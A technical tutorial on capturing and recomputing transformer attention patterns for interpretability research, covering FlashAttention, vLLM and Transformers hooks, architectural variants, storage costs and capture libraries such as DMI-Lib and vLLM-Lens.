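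Dao and colleagues proved that the output equals softmax(QKᵀ)V for any number of blocks, so FlashAttention differs from eager attention only by rounding. The update printed in *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) is unsafe to copy into code because it has an inverse on the factor a, which means dividing by a instead of multiplying. The example would then come out as (3, 6). *H-FA* (2025), a paper on hardware for FlashAttention, prints the multiplication.

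FlashAttention-2 also writes one number per query, the log-sum-exp L = m + ln ℓ. In the example, L = ln 4 + ln 2 = ln 8. You can recover any weight from its score s as exp(s − L). For key 2 this gives 2/8, the correct weight of one quarter. Training requires L because the gradients depend on the pattern, which the backward pass recomputes block by block from the queries, the keys and L.

### Eager attention or recomputation

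Switching to eager attention takes one setting. The model's own code then applies every mask and correction in the right order, and you can edit the pattern before the model uses it. For prompts of a few hundred tokens in research code, there is little reason to use another method.

Recording patterns with eager attention becomes impractical on long inputs. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FlashAttention with Statistics* that all of Qwen3-8B's patterns for one 8,400-token text would take 152 GiB. Serving engines are built around fused kernels and have no setting that returns patterns. Eager attention can also differ from the computation you meant to study. GPT-2 models in the Transformers library have an option that divides the scores by the layer's number. According to a commit message on SemanticDiff, a code viewer, the library silently ignored this option under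 SDPA and FlashAttention until a fix in 2026. Before the fix, anyone who had turned the option on and switched from either of these to eager attention recorded patterns that the model had not used in its normal runs.

Recomputation leaves the fast kernel in place. You save the queries and keys, and later compute only the heads and rows you want. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with 32 query heads, 8 key heads and d = 64, the patterns for 8,192 tokens contain about 2.1 billion numbers, while the queries and keys contain 21 million. This advantage shrinks as the prompt gets shorter and disappears at 80 tokens. If you need very few rows, saving them directly can take less storage. The last row of all 32 patterns has 32 numbers per token, while the keys have 512, so it takes less storage to compute that row during the run and discard the keys.

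Recomputed weights can be more precise too. The usual eager code in a 16-bit model rounds each weight to 16 bits. Volodichev and colleagues compared both methods with a 64-bit reference. The average error in the largest weight of a row was about 0.004 with eager attention and less than a millionth with their own kernels, which keep the weights in 32 bits. Rankings of heads hardly changed with either method (rank correlation of at least 0.998). But recomputation requires reproducing every step between the queries and the softmax, and most mistakes produce a pattern that looks normal.

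If you only need a summary of each row, you may not need the pattern. Volodichev and colleagues extended the FlashAttention loop to also add up the weight on the prompt and the entropy of the row. The largest weight is 1/ℓ, which is 0.5 in the example. For the weight on the previous token or the first token, they compute one score per row afterwards and apply exp(s − L). The total weight that a token receives from all later tokens takes more computation. Each row has its own L, which is available only when the kernel finishes the row, so this total requires a second pass over all the scores. Their kernels do not support sliding windows or capped scores, and layers with these features run normally but return no statistics.

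Another method gives a fused kernel a chosen matrix in place of the values, and the kernel multiplies the pattern by that matrix. If a column of the matrix has a 1 for the first token and 0 for all others, the same column of the output contains every row's weight on the first token. Glassbox, a Red Hat AI plugin introduced in a March 2026 post on the vLLM blog, has a kernel that replaces the values with test vectors to measure properties of the whole pattern without building it.

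### Capturing queries and keys on vLLM

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that recomputes attention patterns for models running on vLLM, a serving engine. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) explains that vLLM has been able to export the residual stream since version 0.18, but without the plugin it cannot export queries, keys or patterns. The plugin adds a worker, which runs inside vLLM and saves queries and keys, and an analyzer, which later computes attention weights from them.

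Their example is a check for prompt injection, an attack in which outside text contains instructions that compete with the real ones. A configuration file names 41 heads in 13 layers of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and sets the capture mode to `last_token`. For each head, the worker then saves the keys of all tokens but only the query of the last prompt token, which is enough to compute the bottom row of the pattern. From these rows, the analyzer calculates the original instruction's share of the total weight on the instruction and the user's text. A low share suggests that the model's attention has moved away from its instruction.

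vLLM processes the tokens of many requests in one batch, so the worker has to cut out the part that belongs to each request. Each request can specify which layers to save. By default, version 1 builds the copying into vLLM's CUDA graphs, which are sequences of GPU operations that the engine prepares once and then replays. Ordinary PyTorch hooks don't run during a replay. The plugin supports them too, but only in what vLLM calls eager mode. That term is misleading here. vLLM's eager mode turns off the CUDA graphs and keeps the fused attention kernel, so the option `--enforce-eager` does not give you patterns.

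Where you capture the tensors matters. The Llama code in vLLM splits the output of one projection into queries, keys and values, then rotates the queries and keys. In some models it also multiplies the queries by a factor that depends on position. It then passes all three to an inner module, `self.attn`, which runs the kernel.

Ko and colleagues present a simplified worker that takes queries and keys from the inputs of attention modules. In the Llama code, only `self.attn` receives queries and keys as inputs, so a hook there saves them after rotation and scaling. A hook one step earlier, on the output of the projection, would save vectors of the same shape, but they would give a different attention pattern.

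A hook you write for `self.attn` receives only the current step's tokens. vLLM may process a long prompt over several steps. It may also reuse the keys of a prefix that two requests share, and those keys never pass through the hook. You can turn off this reuse with `enable_prefix_caching=False`, or read the keys from vLLM's cache, as Glassbox does. When a model is split across several GPUs, each GPU has only some of the heads, so head 0 on the second GPU is not the model's head 0.

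### Recomputing the rows

In the Transformers library, the best place to capture is a custom attention backend, because it receives exactly what the kernel receives. This one runs SDPA as usual and saves what went in and what came out:

```python
import torch
from transformers.masking_utils import sdpa_mask
from transformers import (AttentionInterface, AttentionMaskInterface,
                          AutoModelForCausalLM)
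from transformers.integrations.sdpa_attention import sdpa_attention_forward

store = {}

def sdpa_keep(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    out, _ = sdpa_attention_forward(
        module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs)
    tensors = dict(q=query, k=key, v=value, z=out)
    store[module.layer_idx] = {x: t.detach().cpu() for x, t in tensors.items()}
    store[module.layer_idx]["scale"] = kwargs["scaling"]
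    return out, None

AttentionInterface.register("sdpa_keep", sdpa_keep)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("sdpa_keep", sdpa_mask)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B", attn_implementation="sdpa_keep")
```

After a forward pass, `store[5]` has the tensors of layer 5. The following function turns them into rows of the pattern:

```python
def recover(q, k, scale, rows, cap=None, window=None):
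    q, k = q.float(), k.float()           # heads × tokens × d
    k = k.repeat_interleave(q.shape[0] // k.shape[0], dim=0)
    s = q[:, rows] @ k.transpose(-1, -2) * scale
    if cap is not None:
        s = cap * torch.tanh(s / cap)
    i = torch.tensor(rows)[:, None]       # positions of the readers
    j = torch.arange(k.shape[1])[None]    # positions they can read
    hidden = j > i
    if window is not None:
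        hidden = hidden | (j <= i - window)
    return s.masked_fill(hidden, float("-inf")).softmax(dim=-1)
```

Each step must match what the model did:

1. **Start from the final queries and keys.** In most current models, the rotation by position comes last or nearly last. Leaving it out removes the effect of distance. With d = 2 and a rotation of one radian per token, a query and key that are both (1, 0) have a dot product of 1 at the same position, 0.54 one token apart and −0.99 three tokens apart. Without the rotation it is always 1. Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise each query and key before rotating them, so the raw projections are two steps away from what the kernel receives.
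2. **Give each query head its key head.** Neighbouring heads share keys. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads, heads 0 to 3 use key head 0, heads 4 to 7 use key head 1, and so on. `repeat_interleave` produces this order. PyTorch's `repeat` returns a tensor of the same shape in a different order, and only heads 0, 10, 21 and 31 would then get the right keys.
3. **Compute the dot products and multiply by the scale.** The scale is usually 1/√d, but Granite 3.1 8B, the model in the vLLM Hook example, uses 1/128 with d = 128. The usual formula would make its scores 11 times too large and put nearly all the weight on one token. It is safest to save the scale that the kernel received, as the code above does.
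4. **Cap the scores if the model does.** Gemma 2 replaces each score s by 50 × tanh(s / 50), which keeps it between −50 and 50. Scores of 50 and 60 become 38.1 and 41.7, so the difference between them shrinks from 10 to 3.6. The cap has to come before the mask, because it would turn minus infinity into −50.
5. **Add any position terms and apply the mask.** In a layer with a sliding window of 128, a token can attend to itself and the 127 tokens before it. Many models use a window in some layers and not in others. Batches with padding also need the padding mask, which `recover` leaves out.
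6. **Take the softmax in 32-bit numbers.** `recover` converts the saved tensors before the first multiplication, so the scores are 32-bit as well.

If you can only capture queries and keys before the rotation, you have to rotate them yourself, which involves more settings than the angle. Some models rotate only part of each vector, and the rotation code in vLLM leaves the remaining dimensions unchanged. Models also differ in which dimensions form a pair. Methods for extending a model to longer texts change the angles and sometimes the size of the scores. For example, OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.rope* has a separate factor for rescaling attention scores.

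You can find out what else a model does to its scores from the arguments of its attention kernel. The attention layer in vLLM passes the kernel a score cap, a window and slopes for ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. It also passes the number format of the key cache and the name of another layer whose keys this layer may reuse. The last two are easy to miss. If the cache stores keys in 8 bits, the kernel may use less precise keys than the ones you saved. If a layer reuses another layer's keys, you need to capture them in that other layer. New models keep introducing other changes to the scores. Inkling 2 Small, for which vLLM announced support on November 12, 2026, uses relative-bias attention, which adds a term that depends on the distance between two tokens, so `recover` would need that term too.

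### Architectures that change the pattern

In some models you can follow all these steps and still get a matrix that means something different from the pattern in section 1.

Each head in OpenAI's gpt-oss models has an extra learned score (see section 2), called a sink and written b below. Unsloth's *long context gpt oss training* quotes code that appends the sink to the other scores as one more column before the softmax. This column has no value vector, so its share of the weight adds nothing to the output. According to Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the returned patterns have one column per token and therefore none for the sink. If the example above had a sink of ln 2, the exponentials would total 10 instead of 8, the token weights would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the output would shrink from (1.5, 3) to (1.2, 2.4).

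You can add the sink after an ordinary softmax by multiplying the row by 1 / (1 + exp(b − L)), which is 0.8 here. Hugging Face does the same for one of its fast backends. Rescaling the returned rows to sum to one would undo the sink and make a nearly switched-off head look fully active. Models without learned sinks often put their spare weight on the first few tokens instead, as MIT HAN Lab found in its work on long conversations. A low weight on the first token therefore means something different in gpt-oss than in Llama.

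DeepSeek's latent attention changes how the model stores keys but keeps the softmax pattern. DeepSeek-V3 caches one vector c of 512 numbers per token, and each head derives its key and value from c with its own matrices. All heads also share a rotated key of 64 numbers. For a query q and a head's key matrix W, q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c, so fast code multiplies the query by Wᵀ once and compares the result with the cached vectors. A hook at the kernel then records 128 query heads, a single key head and vectors of 576 numbers. These give the same patterns as the full keys, as long as the scale is still based on the original key length of 128 + 64 = 192. Using 1/√576 instead would make all scores too small by a factor of √3.

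Sparse attention limits which tokens a head can attend to. A fixed window only changes the mask, but in DeepSeek-V3.2 a small scoring network selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the softmax covers only those. Recomputing the row from all keys gives weight to tokens that were never selected and too little to those that were. If the selection in the example had kept only keys 2 and 3, their weights would be 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 1/4 and 1/2. Recovering the pattern therefore requires a record of the selected positions as well as the queries and keys. A zero in such a pattern can mean that the scoring network did not select the token, which doesn't show how the head would have weighted it. Other designs merge several tokens into one key, so a column refers to a stretch of text.

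Linear-attention layers have no softmax. In the simplest version, the layer keeps a matrix M and adds the product of each new token's value and key to it, M ← M + v kᵀ. The output for a query q is Mq, which equals the sum of (q · k_j) v_j over all tokens so far. Each token therefore has a coefficient, q · k_j, but the coefficients needn't sum to one and can be negative. For example, with the query (2, 1) and the keys (1, 0) and (−1, 1), they are 2 and −1.

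The versions in current models also let old content fade, and some overwrite it. A commit in *remove qkv token 256 limitation for ar fusion* on GitHub adds faster code for layers of this kind in Qwen3.5-35B, which use the gated delta rule. Before such a layer stores a new value, it erases part of what it had stored under a similar key. If two tokens have the same unit-length key and the layer overwrites at full strength, the earlier token's coefficient drops to zero even if its key matches the query perfectly. The coefficient therefore depends on all the tokens in between, not just on the query and that one key. The same is generally true of state-space layers such as Mamba, which also carry a running state from token to token. One can calculate the coefficients for such layers, but it is better not to call them attention weights or compare them with softmax patterns.

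Many models mix these layers with ordinary attention, so a pattern's index in `out.attentions` may not match its layer number. Transformers 5 collects patterns only from the module classes in its table. If every fourth layer has softmax attention, starting with layer 3, the tuple has one entry for each of those layers, and `out.attentions[5]` holds the pattern from layer 23.

### Checking the pattern against the head's output

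Whatever the architecture, the model used its weights to mix the values, and you can record the result. If you multiply the recovered pattern by the recorded values, you should get the recorded output of each head, before the output projection W_O:

```python
r = store[5]
q, k, v = r["q"][0], r["k"][0], r["v"][0].float()
A = recover(q, k, r["scale"], rows=list(range(q.shape[1])))
v = v.repeat_interleave(q.shape[0] // v.shape[0], dim=0)
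z = r["z"][0].float().transpose(0, 1)       # heads × tokens × d
error = (A @ v - z).norm(dim=-1) / z.norm(dim=-1)
```

The result is the size of the discrepancy relative to the output, for each head and position. This test covers every step of the recomputation at once, including steps you didn't know the model had. On vLLM, a hook on `self.attn` can save the values and the output in the same place as the queries and keys. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* describes a capture tool, DMI, that saves all four. vLLM Hook's query and key worker saves only the queries and keys, so you need to capture the values and output separately, at least once for each new model.

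In a 16-bit model, the outputs won't agree exactly. Volodichev and colleagues measured average errors of up to 0.0035 in the outputs of 16-bit eager attention and up to 0.0005 in those of their own kernels, and discrepancies of about this size are normal. To tell rounding error from a mistake, you can load the model with `dtype=torch.float32` and repeat the test. Rounding errors will shrink by a factor of a thousand or more, but a discrepancy caused by a missing rotation or a wrong scale will stay as large as before.

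The positions and heads that fail often identify the mistake:

| Where the discrepancy appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| At the first token already | Values matched to the wrong heads, tensors from different layers, or a learned sink |
| From the second token on, in all heads | Scale, rotation or normalisation |
| From the 129th token on, in some layers | A sliding window of 128 that the recomputation leaves out |
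| In most heads, with a few exact matches | `repeat` instead of `repeat_interleave` |
| Only in later requests on vLLM | Missing keys because the engine reused a cached opening |

The first row of the table works because, unless there is a sink, the first token puts all its weight on itself, so its output must equal its own value vector.

A thorough check uses one short prompt and one long one. The long prompt needs to be as long as the texts you plan to study, because some errors appear only past a certain length. A 50-token prompt can't reveal a missing 128-token window, and the extra query scaling in vLLM's Llama code has no effect until the text exceeds a set length. The short prompt is needed because an output has only d numbers, so once a row covers more than d + 1 tokens, many different sets of weights produce the same output. With d = 64, a match at the 500th token doesn't prove that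 every weight in that row is right, but a match on a prompt of up to 65 tokens normally does.

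## Recording from large models and long inputs

A full recording of attention patterns takes layers × heads × n² × bytes per weight, where n is the number of tokens. With 32 layers, 32 heads and two bytes per weight, that is about 2 GB for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 35 TB for one of 131,072. Llama 3.1 8B has this shape, with 8 key heads per layer, d = 128 and d_model = 4,096, and it accepts inputs of that length. The alternatives to storing its patterns are much smaller:

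| Prompt length | Patterns | Queries and keys | Residual stream, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 GB | 0.33 GB | 0.26 GB |
| 8,192 | 137 GB | 2.7 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 131,072 | 35 TB | 43 GB | 34 GB |

You can halve the space attention patterns take by dropping the zeros above the diagonal, and halve it again by storing the attention weights in 8 bits, but it still quadruples whenever the prompt doubles in length. The space for queries and keys grows in proportion to prompt length. For prompts longer than 160 tokens, they take less space than the patterns, and at 131,072 tokens they take about 800 times less. You can also compute queries and keys from a saved residual stream, but you then have to reproduce each layer's normalisation and projections as well as the steps in section 3.

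*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) makes the same calculation for a model with 80 layers and d_model = 8,192, the size of Llama 3.1 70B. Saving one vector per layer and token takes 1.97 GB for a 1,500-token input. Saving the attention patterns from all 64 heads in each layer would take 23 GB for the same input.

Most studies also need many texts. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording the residual stream of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, on 3 billion tokens. The company saved a single layer, which took up about 33 TB after compression. The attention patterns of one 131,072-token prompt in the much smaller Llama take up about as much space.

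### Ways to keep less

For Llama 3.1 8B and a prompt of 131,072 tokens, the main options compare as follows:

| What you keep | Size | What you lose |
|---|---|---|
| The full pattern of one head | 34 GB | All other heads |
| The last row of every head | 0.27 GB | What earlier tokens attend to |
| The 32 largest weights in every row | 26 GB | Weight spread thinly over many tokens |
| Three averages per head | 12 KB | Differences between tokens, and any measure you didn't think of |

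Recording only selected heads works well once you know which ones matter. The vLLM Hook configuration in section 3 selects 41 of the 1,280 heads in Granite 3.1 8B, and Ko and colleagues also list a database tool that reads a single head to find the columns relevant to a question. But someone has to find those heads first, usually on shorter texts, and may miss heads that become active only on long inputs. Selecting heads also reduces the amount of data only by a fixed factor, so even one head's pattern gets large as inputs grow.

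Saving only selected rows of the attention matrix keeps storage from growing quadratically with input length. The last row shows what the model attends to just before it answers, but scoring previous-token or induction heads requires many rows. Beyond 160 rows, saving all queries and keys takes less space. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) does this for long transcripts of AI agents. It saves the queries and keys of every token in one pass through vLLM, and later computes the rows for the tokens where the agent starts a new stretch of reasoning. One pass is enough because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the queries and keys of earlier ones.

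Keeping only the largest weights assumes that a few tokens receive most of the attention. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) supports this for Llama 3 8B by counting the keys needed to reach 75% of the last token's attention weight. Those counts cover only the last row of each text's attention matrix, and they don't guarantee that attention is this concentrated in every head. *SeerAttention* (2024) notes that the amount and location of sparsity vary with the head and the input, so a fixed list of positions would miss large weights. In a head that spreads its attention evenly over 131,072 tokens, the 32 largest weights add up to only 0.02% of the total, so it helps to save the sum of the weights you drop.

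The function below does this with `recover` from section 3, working through the prompt 256 rows at a time:

```python
def top_weights(q, k, scale, keep=32, step=256, **options):
    n = k.shape[1]
    for start in range(0, n, step):
        rows = list(range(start, min(start + step, n)))
        A = recover(q, k, scale, rows, **options)   # heads × rows × n
        w, j = A.topk(min(keep, n), dim=-1)
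        yield rows, w.half(), j.int(), 1 - w.sum(dim=-1)
```

For each row, the function returns the weights, their positions and the dropped total. Rows near the start have fewer than 32 tokens to attend to, so their lists end in zeros. Rescaling the kept weights to sum to one would make a diffuse head look focused. Running the function on a GPU requires first moving `q` and `k` there and calling `torch.set_default_device("cuda")`, since `recover` creates its masks on the default device. At 131,072 tokens, each copy of the scores for 256 rows takes 4.3 GB.

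A fused kernel can also pick out the large weights while the model runs. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) presents FlashInspect, a version of FlashAttention that returns every weight above a threshold τ. A row's total is final only after the last block of keys, but it never shrinks, so a key's share of it can only fall. FlashInspect therefore keeps every key whose share reaches τ when the kernel processes its block, and a second step removes those that end up below τ.

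The four keys from section 3 have exponentials 1, 2, 4 and 1, in two blocks of two. With τ = 0.3, the kernel keeps both keys in the first block because their shares are 1/3 and 2/3. After the second block the total is 8, so keys 3 and 4 have shares of 1/2 and 1/8, and the kernel keeps only key 3 from that block. The final weights of keys 1 and 2 are 1/8 and 1/4, both below τ, so the second step removes them and leaves key 3.

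A row sums to one, so it can contain at most 1/τ weights of size τ or more. With τ = 0.01, that is at most 100 entries per row, however long the prompt. The temporary list is longer because early keys are compared with few others, and Blum and colleagues reserve 16 times as much space for it as for the final list. The kernel marks the result as incomplete if this space runs out, which never happened in their experiments. On Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect increased the average time between output tokens by 4.9%, while recomputing the weights increased it by 22.7%. Like storing a fixed number of weights, using a threshold misses diffuse attention, since a diffuse row returns an empty list.

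Summaries computed inside a hook take almost no storage, but the full pattern has to be in memory for the hook to summarise it. At 131,072 tokens, one layer's patterns take 1.1 TB, far more than a GPU can hold, so you have to compute the summary from blocks of rows or inside the kernel. Averaging over rows also hides how a head's behaviour varies between them. A head that puts half its weight on the previous token in every row has the same average as one that puts all its weight there in half the rows and none in the rest.

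### Searching a long context

Computing every weight for a 131,072-token prompt takes a few minutes on a modern data-centre GPU, which is acceptable for one prompt but too slow for thousands. One possible shortcut comes from methods for speeding up long-context models, which divide the keys into blocks, estimate which blocks match a query, and compute exact scores only for those blocks. *Efficient Pretraining Length Scaling* (2025) cites Quest as an example and warns that the estimation step adds considerable overhead.

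Quest stores the smallest and largest value of each key component in a block, which gives an upper limit on the dot product between a query and any key in that block. If a block has the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), both components lie between 0 and 1, so the limit for the query (2, −1) is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. If you have saved the row's log-sum-exp L from the fast kernel, you can multiply the limit by the model's scale and skip the block whenever exp(scaled limit − L) is below your threshold. This search can't miss a weight above the threshold, and you can repeat it with smaller blocks inside the ones that remain. It saves computation, but you still need all the queries and keys.

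Without L, you would have to normalise over the selected keys alone, which makes their weights too large. A good speed benchmark result doesn't rule out this error. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) compares sparse attention methods on nine tasks with inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. However, a method can preserve the answers to such tasks and still miss weights that matter for studying a head.

You can also train the model to have sparser attention patterns. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens in which only about 0.4% of the attention remained active, with a similar prediction loss. Applying the method to contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens remains an open problem. A trained language model needs fine-tuning for this (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), so the patterns you record are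 those of the fine-tuned model, whose heads may work differently from the original's.

### Why copying to the CPU slows a model down

A GPU is fastest when the CPU sends it work well in advance. A plain `.cpu()` call in a hook makes the CPU wait until the GPU has computed the tensor and copied it over, and the GPU then sits idle until the CPU sends more work. Python hooks also require running without CUDA graphs (see section 3), so the engine has to launch each operation separately.

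Yu and colleagues measured these two costs on Qwen3-1.7B with 64 prompts of 128 tokens. They timed the prefill (the first pass, over the whole prompt) and the decode steps (one new token per request). The table shows the extra time compared with a run that records nothing:

| Method | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's built-in outputs | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch forward hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
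| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| DMI-Lib with its GPU buffer | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The built-in outputs barely disturb the computation, but they block it while the data is transferred. The wait is longest in the prefill, which produces 128 times as much data as a decode step. The version of DMI-Lib with Python callbacks transfers its data in the background, so nearly all its delay comes from disturbing the computation. PyTorch hooks both disturb the computation and block it during the transfer.

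The connection between GPU and CPU limits even a perfect background copy. On an H100, this link moves at most about 64 GB per second. Processing 1,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B takes at least 16 milliseconds on that GPU, while copying the attention patterns over the link takes 32 milliseconds. At 8,192 tokens, processing takes at least about 0.15 seconds and copying the patterns takes more than 2 seconds. Copying the queries and keys instead would take about 0.04 seconds for this longer prompt.

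### DMI-Lib's background buffer

Yu and colleagues released DMI-Lib in May 2026 to keep the transfer out of the model's way. It is the library behind DMI, the capture tool mentioned in section 3, and a recording passes through it in four steps:

1. A small module in the model, called a HookPoint, copies a tensor into a buffer of fixed size on the GPU. The copy is itself a GPU operation, so it can be part of a CUDA graph, and the model continues as soon as it is done.
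2. The GPU writes a short note of where the tensor is and how long it is to memory that the CPU can check cheaply.
3. A separate CPU thread watches for these notes, collects several tensors and moves them to the CPU in one transfer.
4. Further threads restore each tensor's shape, cut it up by request and send the pieces to a database.

The buffer is a ring, so new tensors overwrite those already transferred. Its size is fixed in advance, so it cannot grow into the memory that the engine needs for cached keys and values. With Qwen3-14B, a 2 GB buffer reduced the largest possible batch from 124 requests to 116.

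If the model produces data faster than the link can carry it, the buffer fills up. By default, DMI-Lib then pauses the model until there is room. Users can instead set DMI-Lib to drop the recordings of some requests, either the newest ones or those that don't match a chosen pattern. The model still answers those requests normally. Switching off unneeded HookPoints before a run avoids producing their data.

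Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on an H100 with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and 500 requests from each of two chat datasets. With seven HookPoints per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8% overhead, averaging 3.6%. PyTorch hooks added an average of 46.9%, and NNsight 62.3%. These runs recorded the residual stream, queries, keys, values and MLP activations, but not attention patterns.

The result for patterns was very different. In a prefill-only test with all 325 hooks switched on, including those for the patterns from eager attention, DMI-Lib added 575 to 726% overhead, depending on buffer size, and PyTorch hooks added 807%. A larger buffer only delayed the point at which the model had to wait. In a related test, dropping the recordings of some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

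The low figures for DMI-Lib therefore don't apply to full patterns. The team's example of pattern capture recorded about 0.26 MB from a 17-token prompt on Qwen3-0.6B. Longer inputs require reducing the patterns on the GPU or saving the queries and keys instead. *DMI*, the project's GitHub page, describes the software as a research preview for the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families, so other models may need extra work.

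Goodfire built a similar pipeline into SGLang, another serving engine, with a GPU buffer and separate threads for the transfer and for writing to disk. The pipeline processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Goodfire left out CUDA graphs to keep the code simple. This causes little slowdown if you only run existing texts through the model, because CUDA graphs mainly speed up decoding.

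### Tools that save the residual stream

vLLM's own extraction feature reuses its support for speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes tokens for the large one to check. Some draft models take residual-stream vectors from the large model as input, so the engine already had a way to pass them on. Schmitt-Ulms explains that vLLM now sets up a dummy draft model which does no computation and simply stores these vectors in its own cache. A connector then writes them to a file. The files contain only the prompt tokens, so to record generated text you have to submit it again as a prompt.

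The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction made the engine wait for each write. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes a later version that writes in background threads. It requires you to turn off chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt over several forward passes. The engine must then process the whole prompt in one pass, which can be a problem with long inputs.

The DMI team compared this feature with its own tool on Qwen3-4B. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that at a batch size of 32, prefill throughput fell by 2.7% with DMI and by 41.7% with vLLM's feature, although DMI captured about 13 times as much data. For single requests, the gap was much smaller, with drops of 14.0% for DMI and 20.4% for vLLM's feature. Neither figure includes the overhead of permanent storage.

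vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK's AI Security Institute, also captures only the residual stream. Its developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a model from 2022, and saved one layer's vectors for all tokens. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as the Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as the NNsight version for vLLM and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without any recording. A development version of NNsight matched it on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. vLLM-Lens also handles models that need several machines. On 16 H100s, it ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes.

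Lin announced interp-engine in *Introducing* (August 2026). It runs on vLLM by default and gives access to 34 standard points in a model. Lin reports that its throughput is more than 40 times that of the Transformers library on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Each of these teams benchmarked its own tool, and they chose different models, workloads and baselines. DMI-Lib's 3.6% slowdown is relative to the Transformers library, while vLLM-Lens's 20% is relative to vLLM, which was about ten times as fast as Transformers in that test. vLLM-Lens can therefore finish much sooner despite its higher percentage. Its developers also acknowledge that they ran the comparison on the cluster where they had tuned their code.

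The figures for vLLM Hook are out of date because Yu and colleagues tested version 0, which copied each tensor synchronously and prevented CUDA graphs. They found that producing a first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds with recording, compared with 12 to 34 without it, even at one request per second. Version 1 keeps the graphs, and Ko and colleagues describe its decoding overhead as small. A short benchmark with your own model, prompt length and hooks will be more informative than any of the published comparisons.

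### Separating requests and joining heads

A serving engine joins the tokens of all current requests into one long list, whereas research code keeps each request in a separate row of a batch. If a forward pass contains a prompt of five tokens, another of three, and one new token for a request that is already generating text, the model receives nine tokens in a row. vLLM keeps the boundaries 0, 5, 8 and 9 in a variable called `query_start_loc`, and the names of the requests in `req_ids`. According to the *vLLM-lens* documentation, the plugin uses both to cut out each request's part, so the second prompt gets items 5 to 7.

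With chunked prefill, you also need to know where each chunk belongs in its prompt. If the engine processes a 12,000-token prompt in chunks of 8,192, the second chunk starts at token 8,192, counting from zero. To compute that token's row of the attention pattern, you need the keys from both chunks. Metadata can be confusing, as Goodfire found with SGLang's `seq_lens` field, which means different things during prefill and decoding. An engine may also interrupt a request when memory runs short and recompute it later, in which case the hook records the same tokens twice. Storing each tensor under its request, layer and token position lets the second copy replace the first.

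When an engine splits a large model's heads over several GPUs, you also have to renumber them (see section 3), and you can't detect a wrong number from the pattern itself. If 32 query heads are split over four GPUs, with heads and GPUs both numbered from zero, GPU 2 has query heads 16 to 23, so its head 3 is the model's head 19.

*Masking Stale Observations* ran a 35-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. Each GPU saved its own queries and keys, and a later step joined them in order along the head dimension. DMI-Lib runs a separate copy of its pipeline on each GPU and tags every tensor with its place in the split, so the GPUs don't have to exchange data while recording. Some engines also divide the layers between groups of GPUs, and each tensor must then be tagged with its layer's number in the whole model.

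The residual stream is easier to record than attention patterns. After each attention block and MLP, the GPUs that share a layer add up their results, so each has the same complete vector, and vLLM-Lens records it on only one of them. The GPUs never combine their attention patterns this way, because each GPU computes only its own heads and does not use the others' attention weights.

If requests or heads get mixed up, the rows still sum to one and respect the causal mask, so the tests in section 2 won't detect the error. A better test is to send several prompts of different lengths at once, including one long enough for the engine to split, then run each prompt alone, on a single GPU if the model fits, and compare the patterns head by head.

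## Turning patterns into scores for heads

Recording GPT-2 on twenty prompts gives 2,880 patterns, too many to look through. To identify induction heads, for example, you first decide which entries of the pattern should be large in an induction head. Then you average the weight that each head puts on those entries over a set of prompts, and compare this average, the head score, with a threshold. The blog post *induction heads* gives head 5.1 (layer 5, head 1, both counted from zero) a score of 0.86. On blocks of 32 random tokens that occur twice in a row, the head puts an average of 86% of its weight on the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. Changing the prompts, the chosen entries, the averaging method or the threshold can change the score or whether the head counts as an induction head.

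### The common scores

In these formulas, A[i, j] is the weight from token i to token j, with tokens numbered from 1, and n is the length of the random block.

| Score | Formula | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Mean of A[i, i − 1] | Any text |
| Duplicate-token | Mean of A[i, i − n] over the second copy | n random tokens, repeated once |
| Induction | Mean of A[i, i − n + 1] over the second copy | n random tokens, repeated once |
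| Entropy | Mean over i of −Σⱼ A[i, j] ln A[i, j] | Any text |
| Mean attention distance | Mean over i of Σⱼ (i − j) A[i, j] | Any text |
| Retrieval | Share of an answer's tokens that the head copies | A long text with a planted fact |

The first three scores are averages along a stripe of the pattern and lie between 0 and 1. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight. For row i, it is 0 if all the weight is on one token and ln i if the weight is spread evenly over i tokens. Later rows can therefore have higher entropy, so dividing each row's entropy by ln i (leaving out the first row) makes entropy comparable across prompts of different lengths.

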